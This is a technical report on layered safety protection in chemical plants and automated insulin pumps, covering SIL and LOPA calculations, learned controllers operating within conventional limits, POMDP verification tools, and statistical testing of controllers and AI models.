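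A shield that compares an action's probability of being safe with a threshold can end up blocking every action. If a vessel is equally likely to be low or high, opening and shutting the outlet each have a 50% chance of being safe, so any threshold above 50% blocks both. A shield that works backward from harm always has a permitted action, provided that its model is right and the system starts in one of the sets of possible states that the shield has not ruled out. Designers have to choose in advance what the system does when every action is blocked. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another reading, halting or alerting an operator. They also suggest using the frequency of such cases in testing as feedback for designers.

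*The shield relies on the same faulty sensor.* If a shield had relied on the Texas City level transmitter, the readings would have given it no reason to stop the feed. Confidence intervals account only for errors like those in the test data. If a sensor detects a high level in all 100 tests, a 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 96% to 100%. If dirt later lowers the true rate to 90%, the interval shield's guarantee no longer applies. Adding the fault to the model makes the shield more cautious, but detecting the fault requires an independent measurement. This is one reason plants give their emergency trips separate sensors.

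## Separate safety layers in chemical plants and insulin pumps

Chemical plants put several *protection layers* between a controller's mistake and an accident, and each layer should be able to prevent the accident even if the others fail. By contrast, most of the safeguards in automated insulin pumps depend on one sensor, and the last safeguard is usually the patient.

On a vessel that could overfill, the ordinary control system keeps the level near its target by adjusting valves, and it may include an *interlock*, a rule such as "stop the feed pump at 85%". If the level keeps rising, an alarm alerts an operator, who has to work out what is wrong and act in time. The next layer is a *safety instrumented system*, which trips the plant by shutting the feed valve automatically. It has its own transmitters, logic and valves, and does nothing during normal operation. The last layer is mechanical,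 such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure overcomes its spring. The valve needs no signal or power, but whatever it releases has to go somewhere safe, which did not happen at Texas City. Honeywell's training presentation *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) shows the layers in this order.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies to those in the process industry. Engineers who follow them grade each safety function by its average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. The grades are called safety integrity levels (SILs):

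| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Much of this probability comes from undetected faults. A seized shutdown valve gives no sign of the fault until someone tests the valve or the plant needs it. If such faults occur at a rate λ and technicians test the valve every T hours, a fault goes undetected for half the interval on average, so the probability that the valve fails when needed is about λT/2. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives a rate of 2.1 per million hours for one kind of valve assembly. With yearly tests (T = 8,760), the probability is about 0.0092.

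The association's example has two such valves, either of which can stop the flow. If they failed independently, both would be out of action about 0.01% of the time. But the association assumes that a tenth of faults affect both valves, which raises the figure to about 0.1%. The second valve therefore makes a failed shutdown about nine times less likely, rather than the hundred times expected if the valves failed independently.

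The association calculates a probability of 0.0013 that the whole trip, including transmitters and logic, fails when needed. The valves contribute about 80% of that and the logic less than 0.2%, so more sophisticated logic would hardly improve this trip. Better testing would help more. The probability rises to 0.0034 if yearly tests find only 85% of valve faults and 90% of transmitter faults, and if the transmitters share more faults. The trip would still meet SIL 2, but it would reduce risk by a factor of 295 instead of 777.

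These formulas cover random hardware faults. A program does not wear out, and it makes the same mistake whenever the same inputs recur, so a failure rate per hour is of little use for predicting whether a neural network will respond correctly to a new situation.

### Multiplying the layers

In a *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), engineers start with how often an upset occurs and multiply by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose upsets that could overfill the vessel occur 0.1 times a year. The engineers credit the interlock and the alarm with a failure probability of 0.1 each, and the trip with 0.01:

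0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years

This is correct only if the layers fail independently. If the interlock and the alarm use the same level transmitter, one fault can disable both, so the engineers may count only one of them, and the rate rises tenfold to one accident in 10,000 years. If the control system also uses that transmitter to hold the level, the same fault can cause the upset as well. The engineers may then count neither safeguard against that upset, and the rate is one accident in 1,000 years.

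*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) applies this rule to a vessel that could burst and cause a fire if overfilled. The company accepts at most one death from this cause in a million years and wants to know how reliable a new high-pressure trip has to be.

| | Level control fails | Operator error at startup |
|---|---|---|
| Times per year | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Alarm on the same level loop | No credit | 0.1 |
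| Pressure control in the same system | No credit | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Someone is nearby | 0.1 | 1 |
| Deaths per year without the trip | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |

The total is 0.00012 deaths a year, so the trip may fail at most 0.000001 / 0.00012 = 0.83% of the time, which requires SIL 2. If the team had credited the alarm and the pressure control in both columns, the total would have been 0.000021, and a SIL 1 trip that failed almost 5% of the time would have seemed good enough.

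Beedle thinks the stricter answer may be wrong. The level and pressure loops run in the same control system, but if they use separate input and output cards, a single fault is unlikely to disable both loops and nothing else. A failure of the whole system would probably stop the plant, including the feed to the vessel. Crediting the pressure control would reduce the requirement to SIL 1. Beedle also questions the target, because once such a risk is down to one death in 100,000 years, a cost-benefit analysis would typically justify spending only about £4,000 more on reducing it, which is not enough to buy another engineered layer.

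However, flow can continue after a control system fails. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes an incident involving a unit that recovers gasoline vapor at fuel terminals. When the control system failed, it left the inlet and outlet valves open, and pressure from the storage tank kept pushing liquid through the unit until it came out of the air stack. The overfill protection relied on the control system and failed with it. The over-temperature protection and emergency shutdown relied on the same system. One incident does not show how common such failures are, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence before counting two functions of one computer as separate safety layers.

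IEC 61511 also limits how reliable engineers may assume an ordinary control system to be. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016) explains that when the control system causes the upset, engineers must assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. When it serves as a protection layer, they may claim at most about a tenfold risk reduction. The consultancy Kenexis points to a further limit of two such claims in any one scenario. A learned controller that runs as part of the ordinary control system is subject to the same limits, however good its record.

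Operators do not automatically count as a separate layer either. Chambers says HSE would not accept a claim for an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, has other demands on their time, or has to activate a valve belonging to another layer.

### Learned controllers in working plants

ENEOS Materials uses a learned controller on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had failed to do this because the weather and the feed kept changing. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers trained a reinforcement learning program from the automation company Yokogawa on a simulator. Operators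 then reviewed its suggestions for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. In January 2022 the program took direct control of the valves and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a substandard product.

The program can move the two valves only within fixed limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remain active outside the program, and operators can return to conventional control at any time. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that some operators phoned a manager during the 35 days to ask whether they could switch the program off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The two companies announced that the plant had formally adopted the program after almost a year of testing (Yokogawa, 2023).

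ENEOS reports that the column uses about 40% less steam than under manual control and that the program has run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, and both companies have an interest in the result. Even if the report is accurate, four years is too short to show that dangerous failures are rare. With 95% confidence, four years without one rules out only rates above about 0.75 a year. Engineers conventionally assume a rate of 0.1 a year for an ordinary control loop, and the column would have to run for 30 years without a dangerous failure to support that figure. The case for its safety therefore depends mainly on the layers around the program.

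Google's cooling controllers have a wider choice of actions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sends its chosen action to the data center. A local control system checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit, the system automatically switches to conventional rules, and operators can also make the switch themselves. Google reported energy savings of about 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. It had kept the AI within a narrow operating range even though this reduced the savings.

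Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the mathematics of a similar controller for large buildings. Every five minutes it considers 100,000 combinations of temperature targets and equipment to switch on or off. It can guarantee limits on its own actions, because it never considers an action outside them. Limits on future sensor readings depend on a forecast from a group of neural networks. The controller keeps an action only if

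μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average forecast, σ is the standard deviation of the networks' forecasts, α sets the degree of caution and u is the limit. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7.0°C, the average forecast is 6.6°C and σ is 0.3. With α = 2, the controller uses 7.2°C and discards the action. But all the networks learn from the same records, so they can agree and still be wrong, for instance about a chiller that has just started to fail. Luo and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee these limits. They could tolerate small violations, and the building's own management system could change an action before it reached the equipment.

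Luo and colleagues, who worked for DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, also ran a better comparison than the other projects. At a university and at a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic, the AI and the conventional controller alternated days, so both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as evidence for reinforcement learning, but not the data centers, because it requires a public primary source on which kind of controller they use. Luo and colleagues say, however, that their core algorithm is similar to the one in the data centers.

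Newer deployments give AI different amounts of authority:

- At a data center in Tennessee, FLUIX AI (2026) says its system controlled the cooling directly for several months, within limits set by the operators, and never breached the site's service agreement. Its figure for energy saved, 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, comes from a model.
- At two chemical sites in Germany and Belgium, Evonik uses AI models trained on over a million simulated operating scenarios to recommend settings. Operators make the final decision. In November 2026, the company reported that steam use per unit of product had fallen by about 6%.
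- At a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, Honeywell has demonstrated AI agents that detect and correct abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) carries statements from Honeywell and its customer about the potential gains.

The Abu Dhabi project is the most relevant to the arithmetic above, because responding to abnormal situations is the operator's job in the alarm layer. If the agents use the same sensors as the control system, HSE's reasoning about operators seems to apply to them too, and the plant could not count their response as a separate layer. The agents might still make accidents rarer by correcting upsets early. But if operators get less practice as a result, they may respond worse when the agents fail.

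### Standards and official guidance

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes three ways a plant can combine AI with a safety function. The AI can be part of the safety function, a conventional safety function can protect equipment that an AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design the safety function. The Yokkaichi column and the cooling systems are examples of the second, with an AI controller operating inside conventional limits. Putting AI in the trip itself is much harder to justify.

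The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next edition. The draft text in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers two classes of AI software. Class I is, roughly, software that engineers can develop and check using existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, and the draft allows it only in combination with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part of that companion was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026. The draft does not cover class III, which is software for which nobody has yet identified adequate methods, although the hardware that runs it can still have a safety integrity level (SIL).

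In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in this setting. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and setting thresholds at which plants return to conventional control. It adds that existing international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that critical infrastructure requires.

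The Yokkaichi column and Google's data centers do run without a person approving each move. They meet the agencies' concern instead by limiting what the AI can change and keeping a conventional controller ready. British law leaves room for either approach. HSE says that existing health and safety law applies whatever the technology, so a company has to assess the risks of its AI and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 uses of AI in British industry and give a parallel safety system as an example of a control measure.

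### How automated insulin delivery works

Widely used automated insulin systems are *hybrids*, in which the control program adjusts the background insulin but the patient enters meals. Control-IQ, a program from Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead. It raises the background rate if the prediction is above 160 mg/dL, lowers the rate if the prediction is below 112.5, and stops background insulin if the prediction is below 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can also give a correction dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of the calculated amount.

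An automated insulin pump must dose cautiously because both the glucose measurement and the insulin are slow. Glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood by roughly five to ten minutes. If a patient's blood glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL a minute and the lag is ten minutes, a reading of 90 mg/dL means blood glucose is actually about 60, which is already low. Rapid-acting insulin typically takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. A program that ignored the insulin still active would respond to a high reading with a dose, then give another because the reading had barely changed. Control programs therefore estimate the active insulin and subtract it from the next dose.

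Meals are the hardest part of the hidden state. Suppose a patient needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and eats 60 grams without entering the meal into the system. The meal requires six extra units. If the background rate is one unit an hour and the program can raise it to at most three, delivering those six units takes three hours. Blood sugar is high for most of that time, and it can then fall too low because some of the insulin is still working after the body has absorbed the meal. A higher limit would shorten the period of high blood sugar but allow a larger overdose when the sensor reads falsely high.

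An announced meal that the patient does not eat is more dangerous. If each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 50 mg/dL, six unneeded units would lower it by 300 mg/dL. The program can suspend the pump, but that withholds only one unit an hour, which prevents a drop of 50 mg/dL, and the effect is delayed. Automatic suspension works well against a small surplus that builds up slowly, such as from a background rate that is a little too high at night, but the patient has to eat sugar to counter a large mistaken dose.

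### Trials, recalls and shared failures

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested a pump that stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell to a preset level. Among 247 patients, a measure that combines the depth and duration of nighttime lows was 37.5% lower with the automatic stop than without it. All four patients who had severe lows were in the group without it.

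*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev et al., 2019) compared Control-IQ with a pump and sensor that did not work together automatically. The share of time that patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. No patient in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One Control-IQ patient developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tube that carries insulin under the skin failed. The program could not have corrected this failure by increasing the dose.

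*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022) tested a system that needs less information. Patients entered their weight and, instead of counting carbohydrates, reported whether each meal contained their usual amount, more, or less. Over 13 weeks, their average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, while it stayed at 7.7% under standard care. Severe low blood sugar occurred at a rate of 17.7 events per 100 patient-years with the system and 10.8 under standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial of 219 people is too small to rule out a meaningful increase in such a rare event.

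Recalls reveal faults that trials of this size are likely to miss. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly. The extra communication drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down early and stop delivering insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The app was a convenience for viewing data and giving doses, but it could stop the pump because communication and insulin delivery relied on the same battery.

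In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods. It had received 736 reports of serious injuries and seven of deaths that might be connected with the fault. These figures include users with and without automated pumps. A patient who trusts a false low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin. An automated pump cuts insulin by itself, and its low-glucose alarm makes the cut seem correct.

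A layer calculation shows why the shared sensor matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor reads falsely high for long enough to cause a dangerous dose once in 100 patient-years. A designer assumes that the limit on dose size, the automatic suspension and the low-glucose alarm each fail independently with a probability of 0.1, and so calculates one injury in 100,000 patient-years, the same rate as in the first plant example. But the suspension and the alarm both rely on the faulty sensor, so only the dose limit reduces the risk, and the rate is one in 1,000 patient-years. Among a million users, that means 1,000 injuries a year instead of 10.

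### Observation, speed and safe stops

Plant engineers can usually solve this problem by buying more equipment. They can fit a second transmitter that works on a different principle, connect it to a separate trip and test both every year. A patient with an insulin pump can check the sensor with a finger-prick blood test, which is an independent measurement, but only if they are awake and suspect a fault. No pump sensor directly measures what the patient has eaten, how much exercise they are about to do or whether insulin is leaking onto the skin.

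Harm develops at different speeds in the two settings. A runaway chemical reaction can outpace any operator within minutes, so the trip has to work without one. Filling a large tower can take hours, which gives people time to intervene if they know the true level. A mistakenly large insulin dose typically causes low blood sugar within an hour or two, and a stopped pump can lead to ketoacidosis within several hours. An alert patient can often correct either in time, but a sleeping patient or a small child depends on the alarm waking someone.

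The biggest difference is that stopping protects a chemical plant better than it protects a person using an insulin pump. Shutting a feed valve removes the cause of an overfill, and the vessel can usually stay shut for days. Suspending a pump does not remove insulin already in the body, and too long a suspension is itself dangerous, which is why the pump in the 2013 trial restarted after two hours. A vessel can also have a relief valve to release excess liquid. The nearest equivalents for insulin are sugar and glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, but with an insulin-only pump someone has to give them. A pump's most important safeguard is therefore the one that blocks a dangerous dose before delivery, and it should not depend entirely on the reading that prompted the dose.

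## Verifying the system before release

Before releasing a system, its developers can prove properties of a mathematical model of it, test the system itself, or do both. A proof covers every situation in the model, including those too rare to appear in a test. But the proof applies to the real plant or patient only as far as the model is accurate.

### Checking one controller

*Probabilistic model checking* calculates how likely an event is in a model. The engineer supplies the model and a question, such as whether fewer than 1% of batches end in an overflow. A program then computes the answer from the model's probabilities instead of estimating it from random runs.

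The simplest task is to check one given controller with limited memory. Such a *finite-state controller* has a fixed set of memory states and rules for choosing an action and updating the memory after each observation. Pairing every state of the plant with every memory state gives a Markov chain, a model in which only chance determines what happens next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller fills a vessel and stops the feed as soon as its sensor reads "high". In each minute at a normal level, filling continues normally with probability 90%, the batch finishes safely with probability 9%, and the level becomes high with probability 1%. In each minute at a high level, the sensor has an 80% chance of detecting it. If it doesn't, the vessel is equally likely to overflow or to stay high for another minute. Let x_N and x_H be the chances of an eventual overflow from a normal and a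 high level:

x_H = 0.1 + 0.1 · x_H

x_N = 0.9 · x_N + 0.01 · x_H

The solutions are x_H ≈ 0.111 and x_N ≈ 0.011, so about 1.1% of batches overflow. A realistic model has one equation for each pair of plant state and memory state, so 20,000 plant states and ten memory states give 200,000 equations. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that the time to solve them grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the controller.

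### Bounding what any controller could achieve

Engineers may also want to know the best result any controller could achieve with the available sensors. This is much harder to compute, because the best action depends on the belief, and there are infinitely many possible beliefs. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes how two model checkers, PRISM and Storm, instead calculate upper and lower bounds on this result.

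To compute the upper bound, the program solves the problem at a grid of selected beliefs. Suppose it is bounding the highest possible chance of avoiding an overflow, and the grid contains the beliefs that the level is high with probability 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The program treats a belief of 30% as an 80% chance of being at the 25% point and a 20% chance of being at the 50% point, and assumes that the controller is told which one applies. This extra information cannot make the best controller worse, since the controller could ignore it. If the best chance of avoiding an overflow is 90% at the 25% point and 80% at the 50% point, then at 30% it is at most 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%.

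Any actual policy gives a lower bound, because the best policy is at least as good. Storm explores a limited number of the beliefs reachable from the starting one, and assumes that the controller switches to a simple policy beyond those.

Suppose the plant needs a 99% chance of avoiding an overflow. If the lower bound is 99.2%, the engineers have a policy that is good enough. If the upper bound is 98%, no policy can meet the requirement, and they need a better sensor or a different vessel. If 99% lies between the bounds, they can try a finer grid or explore more beliefs.

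### What no algorithm can compute

PRISM's and Storm's bounds are correct, but more computing time is not guaranteed to bring them together. In 2003 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every POMDP, the highest probability of eventually reaching a chosen set of states. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can even guarantee an estimate within one third of the true probability.

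Many narrower questions do have answers:

| Question | What an algorithm can do for every POMDP |
|---|---|
| Can a policy earn a given total reward within a fixed number of steps? | Decide it, though the computation can become enormous |
| What is the highest discounted reward? | Approximate it as closely as desired |
| Can a policy reach the target with certainty? | Decide it |
| What is the highest probability of staying safe forever? | Approximate it, but not always decide whether it exceeds an exact limit |
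| What is the highest probability of eventually reaching the target? | Neither decide nor approximate it in general |
| How safe is one given finite-state controller? | Calculate it efficiently |

Whether a policy can reach a goal with probability 1 is decidable because the answer depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) uses this to replace the infinitely many beliefs, which are probability distributions over states, with finitely many sets of states.

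Never filling a vessel would prevent an overflow, so engineers will usually ask for the chance of finishing a batch without one. Finishing a batch requires reaching a target as well as staying safe, so the impossibility result applies. Engineers can avoid this by setting a deadline for the batch or by checking one proposed controller.

Fijalkow and colleagues also identify a class of models for which approximation is always possible, those in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. This class includes a model of a patient with a fixed but unknown response to a drug, if everything else about the patient is visible, but not a model of a transmitter that can fail without any sign.

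Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy keeps the chance of staying safe above a given limit, then some finite-state controller does too. A program that tries ever larger controllers and checks each one will therefore find a safe controller if one exists, but may search forever otherwise.

### What current tools can handle

In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the model checker Storm on a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The version with hidden information has 22,469 states and 546 observations, and Storm's lower and upper bounds on the probability of winning agree to five decimal places, at 0.63135. This is an easy case for its size, because a player who remembers every move knows how much fruit remains. When another player secretly steals fruit before the game begins,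 the best probability of winning is 0.660, compared with 0.666 for a player who can see everything. Storm took much longer to check this version than the fully visible one.

The tools can fail on much smaller problems if the beliefs are more complicated. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave each program an hour and 32 gigabytes of memory. On a grid-navigation problem of length 4, PRISM ran out of time or memory at grid resolutions above 11. (At a resolution of 4, neighboring beliefs differ by steps of 25%, as in the vessel example.) On a refueling problem, Storm ran out of memory at resolutions above 5. PAYNT, which searches for finite-state controllers, timed out on controllers with more than five memory states. These tests used the default settings, and tuning would typically improve the results.

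The number of grid points grows very quickly with the number of states. At a resolution of 10, the grid contains 11 beliefs for two states and about 20 million for 20 states.

The length of a task can affect verification time more than the number of states does. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026), which checks policies against several candidate models over a fixed number of steps, found that computing time rose only slightly with the number of states but steeply with the number of steps. Its method was thousands of times faster on average than an earlier one on problems where the computation finished. Benchmarks can also make a tool look more capable than it is. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) found that every problem in an earlier collection had only finitely many reachable beliefs, so it added problems with infinitely many.

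### Evidence for the model's numbers

A proof assumes that the transition and sensor probabilities are correct, so a program can calculate correctly and still give the wrong overflow rate. If the vessel's sensor detects a high level only 60% of the time instead of the assumed 80%, the same equations give an overflow in 2.5% of batches instead of 1.1%.

Volk and colleagues show that small errors in probabilities can greatly change the result. In the fully visible version of the board game, they let the probability of each side of the die differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36. The best probability of winning then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. They point out that this change matters far more than how well the player plays. Estimating a single probability of 1/6 to within 1/36, with 95% confidence, takes about 690 observations, and halving the margin takes four times as many. A plant that has started up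 19 times in five years has far too few startups for estimates this precise.

More data will not help if the model leaves out a state, such as a tower filled above its transmitter's range. The property being verified may also be wrong. For example, a controller that always overflows the vessel after 61 minutes can satisfy "no overflow within 60 minutes". For these reasons, Hawkins and colleagues advise using formal proofs of autonomous systems cautiously and alongside testing.

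### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A failure rate limit of one in 1,000 requires 2,995 trials without a failure, and one in 10,000 requires 29,956. A single failure raises the first figure to about 4,700. The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use, that testers notice every failure, and that the system stays the same throughout. A team that changes the system or its environment has to restart the trials, as the University of York points out in its material on testing automated driving.

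Random trials are also a poor way to learn about rare situations. If a dangerous state occurs in one case in 1,000, a campaign of 2,995 trials will include it about three times. A system that mishandles half of these cases fails once in 2,000 cases overall, so it has a 22% chance of passing every trial. Three correct responses to the dangerous state show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate in that state is no higher than 63%. Showing that the rate is below 10% would take 29 correct responses, or about 29,000 random trials. Testers who can create the dangerous state deliberately would need only 29 trials.

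### Making rare failures common in simulation

*Importance sampling* makes rare events more frequent in a simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one run in 1,000, 1% of the runs with a fault end in an accident, and runs without a fault are always safe. The true accident rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably include no accident. If an engineer makes the fault occur in half of the runs, each run with a fault counts as only 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a run. Out of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have the fault and about 50 end in an accident, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000.

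Importance sampling can estimate the probability of very rare events quickly and accurately. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several tools on a model of three connected queues. The probability that the second queue reaches a length of six before it empties is 9.23 in 10 billion, so ordinary simulation would need about a billion runs to see this happen once. DFTRES, a tool that uses importance sampling, estimated 9.2 in 10 billion after one minute.

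DFTRES badly underestimated another probability for the same queues, that of the second queue reaching six within a time limit. The true value is 9.0 in 100 million. After five minutes, DFTRES estimated 0.86 in 100 million with a margin of error of 0.1, about ten times too low, and after 30 minutes its estimate was still 1.3 in 100 million. Importance sampling can fail like this when runs under the altered probabilities rarely follow one of the main routes to the event. The margin of error is calculated from the runs that took place, so it doesn't account for a route they missed.

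*Importance splitting* keeps the probabilities unchanged and copies the runs that come close to the event. For a vessel, the simulator might make ten copies of every run that reaches 80% full and ten more of each run that reaches 90%, giving each copy less weight. MODES, a tool that uses splitting, estimated the second probability at 9.1 ± 0.3 in 100 million. Using both methods is safer than trusting one tool's margin of error, because engineers can investigate when the estimates disagree.

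### Searching for failures

When engineers want an example of a failure more than an estimate of how often it happens, they can let a search program choose the disturbances in a simulation. For the vessel controller, the program might vary the feed rate, the valve delay and when the transmitter sticks. It measures how close each run came to an overflow and changes the disturbances to get closer. It can also favor likely disturbances, so that it doesn't report an accident that needs six simultaneous faults.

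If the program finds a failure, engineers know that the simulated system can fail in that way and can start work on it immediately. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the program did not sample cases at random and so the formula for failure-free trials does not apply.

Chakraborty and colleagues use a related search to build controllers, with a model checker in place of a simulator. In their example, a robot on a small grid can sense only the color of the cell it is in. Each move works with probability 90% and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The first proposed controller always moved right. The model checker found a path, with a probability of about 66%, on which four successful moves took the robot off the grid. The program used this path to give the controller more memory. The new version moves right three times and then goes back and forth between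 two safe cells. It stays safe with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, which meets the required 70%. In the other 27.1% of cases, a move fails and the robot turns too early, because the controller counts its moves but can't detect whether they worked.

### When simulated sensors are too clean

All these results depend on the simulator, and simulated sensors often have simpler errors than real ones. A simple simulator might add an independent random error to each reading, while a real sensor can drift, stick or stay wrong for hours.

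Suppose a glucose sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL, both in the simulator and in real patients. The pump averages the last four readings and stops delivering insulin if the average is below 70. The patient's true level is 60. In the simulator, the four errors are independent, so the average's error has a standard deviation of 5, and the pump fails to stop 2.3% of the time. If a real sensor's error is the same for all four readings, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the pump fails to stop 16% of the time.

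Comparing individual readings would not reveal this problem, because their errors are equally large in both cases. Engineers also have to compare how long errors last, whether they grow near dangerous values, and how often readings are missing. At Texas City, the real transmitter's reading fell as the tower filled, which falsely suggested that the level was dropping. A simulated transmitter that stayed at 100% once submerged would have kept indicating a high level, so a controller tested with it could have looked safer than it was.

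Hawkins and colleagues suggest using real components to supply some of the simulator's inputs, such as an actual sensor instead of a formula for its errors. Replaying recorded readings can also include real faults, but the patient in a recording doesn't respond to the new controller's doses. A replay can therefore test how the system estimates the state, but not the effects of its actions.

### Staging the dangerous situations

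Scenario tests put the system into chosen situations, such as those on the list of hazardous scenarios. For the insulin pump, one test would combine a real rise in blood sugar with a sensor that shows no change. For the tower, testers would fill a simulated tower above the transmitter's range and check whether the controller stops the feed.

The University of York lists several difficulties with such tests. *Controllability* is whether testers can set the relevant conditions. They can choose what a simulated patient eats and how strongly the patient responds to insulin, but they can control much less in a real patient. *Observability* is whether testers can see what happened, which for a hidden state requires a separate measurement, such as a blood sample. *Repeatability* is whether the same test gives the same result each time, which it may not when outcomes are random.

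Testers also have to choose which combinations of conditions to cover. Ten conditions with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values from any two conditions. Testing pairs can still miss failures that involve more than two conditions, such as the Texas City accident, which involved a tower filled too high, a misleading transmitter and a broken alarm.

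Small changes to a scenario can matter more than testers expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 136 simple tasks, each in four versions that differed only in details such as names, order or layout. In one spatial task, 15 of the models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong runs. A test that used only one of the other three versions would have missed the weakness in most of the models. The result also shows that models from different companies can share a fault, which makes it risky to use one model to check another.

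Automated driving is the field with the most research on pre-release tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) finds this research fragmented, with no sound basis for judging how much each method contributes. Developers therefore have to justify their choice of tests case by case.

### Running each test more than once

A conventional controller gives the same output whenever it starts from the same memory and receives the same inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may pass a test once and fail it the next time. Kelly and colleagues ran every version of every task six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four runs picked from the six are all right is

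C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with five right answers out of six has a single-run accuracy of 83%. It is certain to have at least one right answer among any four runs, but the chance that all four are right is only 5/15, or 33%.

The table shows four of the models at their highest tested reasoning settings:

| Model | Right on a single run | Right on four runs of one version | Right on all 16 runs of four versions |
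|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

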